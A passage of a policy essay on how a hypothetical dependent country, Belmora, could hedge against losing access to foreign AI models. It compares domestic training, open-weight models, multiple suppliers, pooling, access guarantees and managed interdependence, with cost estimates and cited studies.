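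A much bigger economy also doesn't automatically give a country control over others. The United States produces about fifteen times as much as Russia, but it can't dictate to Russia because both have nuclear weapons. A hundredfold lead might change that if it allowed the richer country to destroy or block the other's weapons, but neither model covers this. Belmora, which has no nuclear weapons and depends on a foreign AI model, would be easy to pressure long before any country had such a lead.

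The belief that a lead could become permanent may be dangerous even if it is wrong. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that expecting an overwhelming and lasting advantage could drive countries into an all-out race, with serious risks to American security. A government that thought it was about to fall behind permanently might sabotage its rival's data centres, or attack, while it still could. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that rivals have less to gain from attacking it. This would be worth doing even if λₓ turned out to be negative, because governments will have to act before anyone can measure it.

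## What dependent countries can fall back on

Belmora's government can prepare to lose its AI supplier, even though it can't know whether AI progress will reinforce itself or whether the US government will repeat the order that took two models offline in June 2026. The cost estimates for the first two options below come from Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Option | Rough cost | What it protects against | How it can fail |
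|---|---|---|---|
| Train a leading model at home | Billions of dollars, rising every year | Losing foreign models | The model falls behind within months |
| Run an open-weight model on domestic machines | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing a foreign service overnight | Developers stop publishing models, or chips run out |
| Buy from both producer countries | A second round of testing and training | A decision in one capital | One producer demands that the buyer drop the other |
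| Pool resources with other countries | A share of a large bill | Being too small to build anything | Partners disagree or leave |
| Negotiate a guarantee of access | Concessions | Sudden, unexplained cutoffs | The guarantor breaks its promise |
| Offer something the producers need | Depends on the asset | Deliberate pressure | The producers find it elsewhere |

### What governments have started

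Most governments that worry about dependence have begun by buying computers. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists 184 government-backed projects to build computing capacity, models or datasets at home, and 59% involve infrastructure. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed spending, down from over two-thirds when CNAS launched the index in April 2026. Outside the ten biggest spenders, few governments have disclosed more than a few hundred million dollars. These totals are only a rough guide because they mix announced plans with money already spent.

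About 70% of these projects had a foreign partner in April and 63% by August, and four-fifths of those partnerships include an American company. The fall may overstate the decline in foreign dependence, because a project with no disclosed partner can still run on imported chips. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a national data centre only shifts a country's exposure from American clouds to another part of the American supply chain. That shift still helps, because a government can keep using chips it owns after the supplier stops selling.

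CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 67 countries with at least one sovereign AI project, and 40% of them have only one. India has 11, more than any other country. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasts India, a lower-middle-income democracy of over 1.4 billion people with a large pool of talent, with the UAE, a small, wealthy monarchy that can spend on a large scale. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, India wants models that are useful in Indian languages and public services, and isn't trying to match the best American ones. It still relies on foreign money and chips. For example, the UAE financed a supercomputer for India that runs on American chips. Kenya has used its geothermal power to attract foreign partners for a data-centre campus, which brings in computing capacity but leaves Kenya dependent on foreign hardware and platforms.

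### Training a model at home

A country that trained its own leading model would keep it even if every foreign supplier withdrew. But Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of hardware and energy for a final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that the largest runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. If that growth continued, a run in 2030 would cost about $43 billion, though growth may well slow because developers are running short of power and capital. The country would also need a cluster of around 100,000 chips, at $3 billion to $5 billion, and researchers whom the leading companies already pay very highly.

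Even Britain isn't trying to keep up with the largest AI developers. It has committed £2 billion to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, but its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much.

Matching a model from a few years ago is far cheaper. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Matching a model that cost $1 billion to train in 2027 would take less than a twentieth of the computing power three years later. South Korea has already built a fairly large model on a modest budget. CNAS reports that a consortium led by SK Telecom trained one with 519 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in about 73 days on at most 1,536 Nvidia chips. Amazon's cloud charges $98 an hour for a machine with eight H100s, a slightly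 older Nvidia chip. At that rate, the chip time would have cost no more than about $33 million.

About 40% of national model projects now train from scratch, partly because governments fear losing access to foreign models. CNAS finds that all of the resulting models lag far behind the leaders. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for China's Kimi K3. Some still do particular jobs well. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model trained in Switzerland, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's models.

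Training models domestically therefore makes sense for languages and tasks that foreign companies neglect, and it gives local engineers practice, but it is a poor way to replace the best American models.

### Running a downloaded model

Belmora could download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, where no supplier could switch it off or change it. How much Belmora would lose in quality depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

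*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each leading open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. This lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in early November.

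Other measures put open models further behind. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the longer lag may be closer to what a tax office would notice in its own work.

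Large models such as Kimi K3 need a lot of hardware. At one byte per parameter, K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s, and the model needs more memory for the text it is processing. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a large cluster imply a price of $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million. Even a small state can afford that, but one installation can serve only a limited number of people at once.

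Moonshot's fees for its hosted service give a rough idea of what a government might spend. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports a price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. If each of Belmora's 100,000 officials gave the model 200,000 tokens to read every working day and got 20,000 back, the cost would be 60 cents per official per day, or about $13 million a year in total. Agents that work for hours on their own could easily use ten times as many tokens. Running the model on Belmora's own machines would also cost more per token than these fees if the machines stood idle at night.

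Domestic machines still need imported chips. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. If both producers refused to sell chips to Belmora, it couldn't replace broken machines, serve more officials or run larger models.

A government can also lose most of the protection of an open-weight model by running it through a cloud company, as many organisations do, because the company can cut off access as easily as any other supplier can. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, own enough machines to run them, and regularly practise switching over.

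### Whether the producers could close this route

Moonshot chose to publish Kimi's weights and could decide not to publish those of its next model. The Chinese government could also forbid such releases, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese targets. Belmora would still have the models it had already downloaded, and could use Ergo or other American open-weight models for newer abilities. By Raschka's figures, it would then lag by about six months instead of three.

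The United States has considered restricting the use of Chinese models. When reports of this appeared in July 2026, two groups of companies objected within three days, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. On 22 July, an association writing for 179 founders and companies asked officials to base any safeguards on what models can do and who uses them, rather than on whether their weights are published. It also distinguished between a model operated by a company in a hostile country and a copy that Americans run themselves. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. By September, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

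The idea could return, though. If the United States barred Chinese models from federal contract work, for example, a Belmoran company working on an American government contract might have to stop using them.

Washington could also make similar limits a condition of chip sales, since it has already required the UAE to restrict its cooperation with China. Belmora would then need American permission to run a Chinese model on its own machines.

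### Spreading the risk

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and running an open-weight model domestically. Fees needn't be an obstacle, since Kimi K3.1 Pro costs the same to use as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the extra cost would come from testing two models on real work and keeping the tax office's software compatible with both.

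With an American and a Chinese supplier, Belmora could keep working if either government cut it off. But both governments might be able to obtain its data, and either might demand that it drop the other's supplier. CNAS found that Chinese models were largely absent from national projects before 2025 but had appeared in six countries by mid-2026, including Egypt, Singapore and even the UAE.

Small countries can also share machines that none of them could afford alone. The University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for computers that should serve about 300 users at five or more African institutions by the third year. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the European Union plans four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Five would have about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the roughly 550,000 already in one American cluster, Colossus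 2. Europe will also import the chips, and its industrial electricity costs about twice as much as in the United States.

Countries that share infrastructure depend on their partners. Britain helped pay for Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, but lost access to its encrypted signal for governments when it left the EU. Britain began designing a replacement, then gave up in 2020. Countries that pool computers should therefore agree in advance on who can use them in a crisis and what a member that leaves can take with it.

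### Promises of access

A contract with a company doesn't bind that company's government. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to negotiate with each other for published criteria, consultation before any restriction, exceptions for allies, and remedies if access stops anyway. The United States already has a scheme that could include such terms. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) describes the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies compete for federal support to sell bundles of AI technology and infrastructure abroad.

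Even an unreliable promise has some value. In the earlier example, a sudden withdrawal would cost Belmora 280 million, so a promise that lowered the yearly chance of a withdrawal from 10% to 5% would be worth 14 million a year. But the officials who wanted to cut off access in an emergency would probably also decide whether the promise still applied.

Belmora would be safer with something it could physically hold, such as a copy of the model on machines that the supplier can't reach. The Pentagon has this with Claude, which is why Anthropic couldn't switch it off there. Suppliers would hesitate to offer the same to many foreign governments, because each copy gives thieves another chance to steal the weights.

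### Something the producers need

The UAE has bargained with money and energy. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that it has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* finds that agreements in the Gulf pair local funding with American technology but differ a lot in how much control American companies keep. Tanner and colleagues describe a 2024 partnership in which the UAE's G42 owns the buildings and machines while Microsoft controls their operation. The UAE has gained a great deal of computing capacity this way, but it has less control over it than ownership suggests.

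Before a company builds a data centre in Kenya, it can compare Kenya with every other country that has cheap power. Afterwards it can't move the building, so Kenya can ask for more, such as computing time for its own ministries. But the chips go out of date within several years, and a company that felt cheated might not replace them. Kenya would do better to get the computing time written into the first contract.

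South Korea's memory chips and the Netherlands' lithography machines are stronger assets, because AI producers couldn't replace them quickly. They work best as a deterrent, since a government that stopped selling them would badly hurt its own companies. Belmora has nothing like this, so it would have to offer money, energy or political support.

### Managed interdependence or another Galileo

Tanner and colleagues, writing for Brookings, recommend an approach they call "managed interdependence". A government lists what it depends on at each layer of the supply chain and asks four questions about each layer:

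1. Would a disruption here hold up everything else?
2. Could the government improve its position within about three to five years?
3. Do real alternatives exist?
4. If not, could rules, more suppliers or better technical design reduce the harm?

Advanced chips are critical for Belmora, but it can't make them and has few alternatives, so the best it can do is buy spares early. It has much better options for the tax office's software, which is also critical. It could rewrite the software to work with several models, which would make it easier to leave any one supplier.

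Tanner and colleagues think that trying to own every layer would waste money on duplicate or unused projects, divide markets, and could protect weak domestic companies from competition. Belli considers self-sufficiency impossible for most countries. He wants them to use open technology that works with other systems and to keep the ability to make their own choices.

Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, is the best precedent for going further. European countries were close allies of the United States and could use GPS for free, but they built their own system because the United States could deny them access in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that assurances between allies are never fully credible. Galileo began operating in 2016, 17 years after the European Commission proposed it. Many phones now use both systems, which gives people more accurate positions in normal times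 and a backup in a crisis.

A leading AI model is much harder to duplicate than a satellite navigation system. A navigation satellite does the same job for ten years or more, so a system that arrived late could still match GPS, but a model that arrived two years late would be far behind, and its builders would immediately have to pay for the next one. Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, is therefore a better argument for owning the computers that run models than for building a leading model. If its foreign supplier withdrew, a tax office could still collect taxes with a slightly old model on its own computers, much as a European ship could navigate with Galileo if it lost GPS.

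Managed interdependence relies on somebody being willing to trade. If both producers refused to sell chips to Belmora, more suppliers and better contracts would help little. A country that fears this has a reason to buy more machines than it currently needs, even if some stand idle.

### A late model or late adoption

Using an open-weight model and adopting AI slowly both delay a country's gains. The table compares these delays using Latham-Proença's formula, though Latham-Proença doesn't make this comparison. The formula gives the income gap as $e^{B \times D}$, where *D* is the delay in years and *B* is how much AI eventually adds to growth. The table uses two values of *B*, the central scenario's 16 percentage points and a lower value of three points.

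| Delay | Income lost if AI adds 16 points to growth | Income lost if AI adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (best open-weight model) | Would be 4% higher without the delay | Would be 0.8% higher |
| 6 months (best American open-weight model) | 8% higher | 1.5% higher |
| 10 months (longest lag on private tests) | 14% higher | 2.5% higher |
| 10 years (slow adoption) | Five times as high | 35% higher |

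Cutting three months from a ten-year adoption lag would help a country as much as replacing its open-weight AI model with the newest closed one. But much larger cuts are possible. Lowering firms' interest rate from 20% to 5%, as in the earlier example, would shorten the lag by three years and make income about 62% higher in the central scenario. If the economic model is roughly right, power, finance and skills matter much more than having the newest AI model. Most countries would then gain more from following India's focus on putting AI to use than from spending the same money on training models.

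The comparison assumes that developers keep publishing good models. If they all stopped, the three-month lag would grow by a month every month. After two years, income in the central scenario would be 43% higher without the lag, and the gap would still be growing. A country also has to own enough chips to do the work. If it can run only a tenth of the copies it needs, it loses far more than 4%.

Cyber defence is different, because an attacker who is slightly ahead can do a lot of damage. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured how far open-weight models lag on hacking tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's latest tests, reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*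 (2026), suggest that the lag has stayed about the same. Kimi performed about as well on three simulated networks as a closed model from June.

Belmora's defenders could therefore use a model as good as the ones criminals can download, but they might face a foreign intelligence service with something better. They would also have to work faster. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch AI tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on six versions of Firefox, and that the model built working attacks for about $1,000 each by studying fixes that hadn't yet reached users. A better model would help Belmora find such flaws first, but installing updates quickly would also help and would cost much less. Woodward and Rogoyski think that money spent on basic security almost certainly gives a poor country more protection than money spent on training models.

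The comparison also fails if AI progress becomes much faster. If the leader's output doubled every three months, a country three months behind would produce half as much. Developers would also have more reason to keep their best models secret, so the lag would probably grow just as each month of delay came to matter more.

### Who gains control

These options can reduce a foreign supplier's power without giving citizens more power. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can remove the safeguards and use the model for surveillance that a foreign company might have refused to support. Tanner and colleagues warn that national AI systems can become tools of digital authoritarianism. If a domestic company runs the machines, it can overcharge the government or threaten to withdraw, much as the foreign supplier could. Voters can at least change the laws that govern a domestic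 company, if their votes still count.

Guarantees and bargains mostly strengthen ministers, who may keep the terms secret. Parliaments would have more control if they had to approve the agreements and could read them in full. Pooling prevents any government from misusing the shared computers on its own, but makes it harder for voters to know whom to blame when something goes wrong.

An open-weight model can help citizens if people outside the government can run it. If a tax office used one to assess claims, for example, a newspaper or a court could run the same claims through the model and check whether the results were fair. Understanding why the model produced those results would be harder, because developers rarely publish all their training data. Mozilla found no full recipe for the training data in any of 16 notable open releases. The public consortium that built Apertus, however, published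 its data and training code. In New Zealand, a broadcaster is developing speech models for the Māori language under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that provided them.

Cheap power and credit would speed up AI adoption and bring Belmora's firms more growth, but they would also help those firms replace workers sooner, which would weaken workers' bargaining power. Spending on skills is safer for citizens because it can keep people in important jobs. If Belmora keeps twenty tax inspectors practised at their work, they can take over when a supplier withdraws and notice when the model starts rejecting honest claims. They can also refuse an order to harass the government's critics, so a government that wants to give such an order has a reason to dismiss the inspectors.
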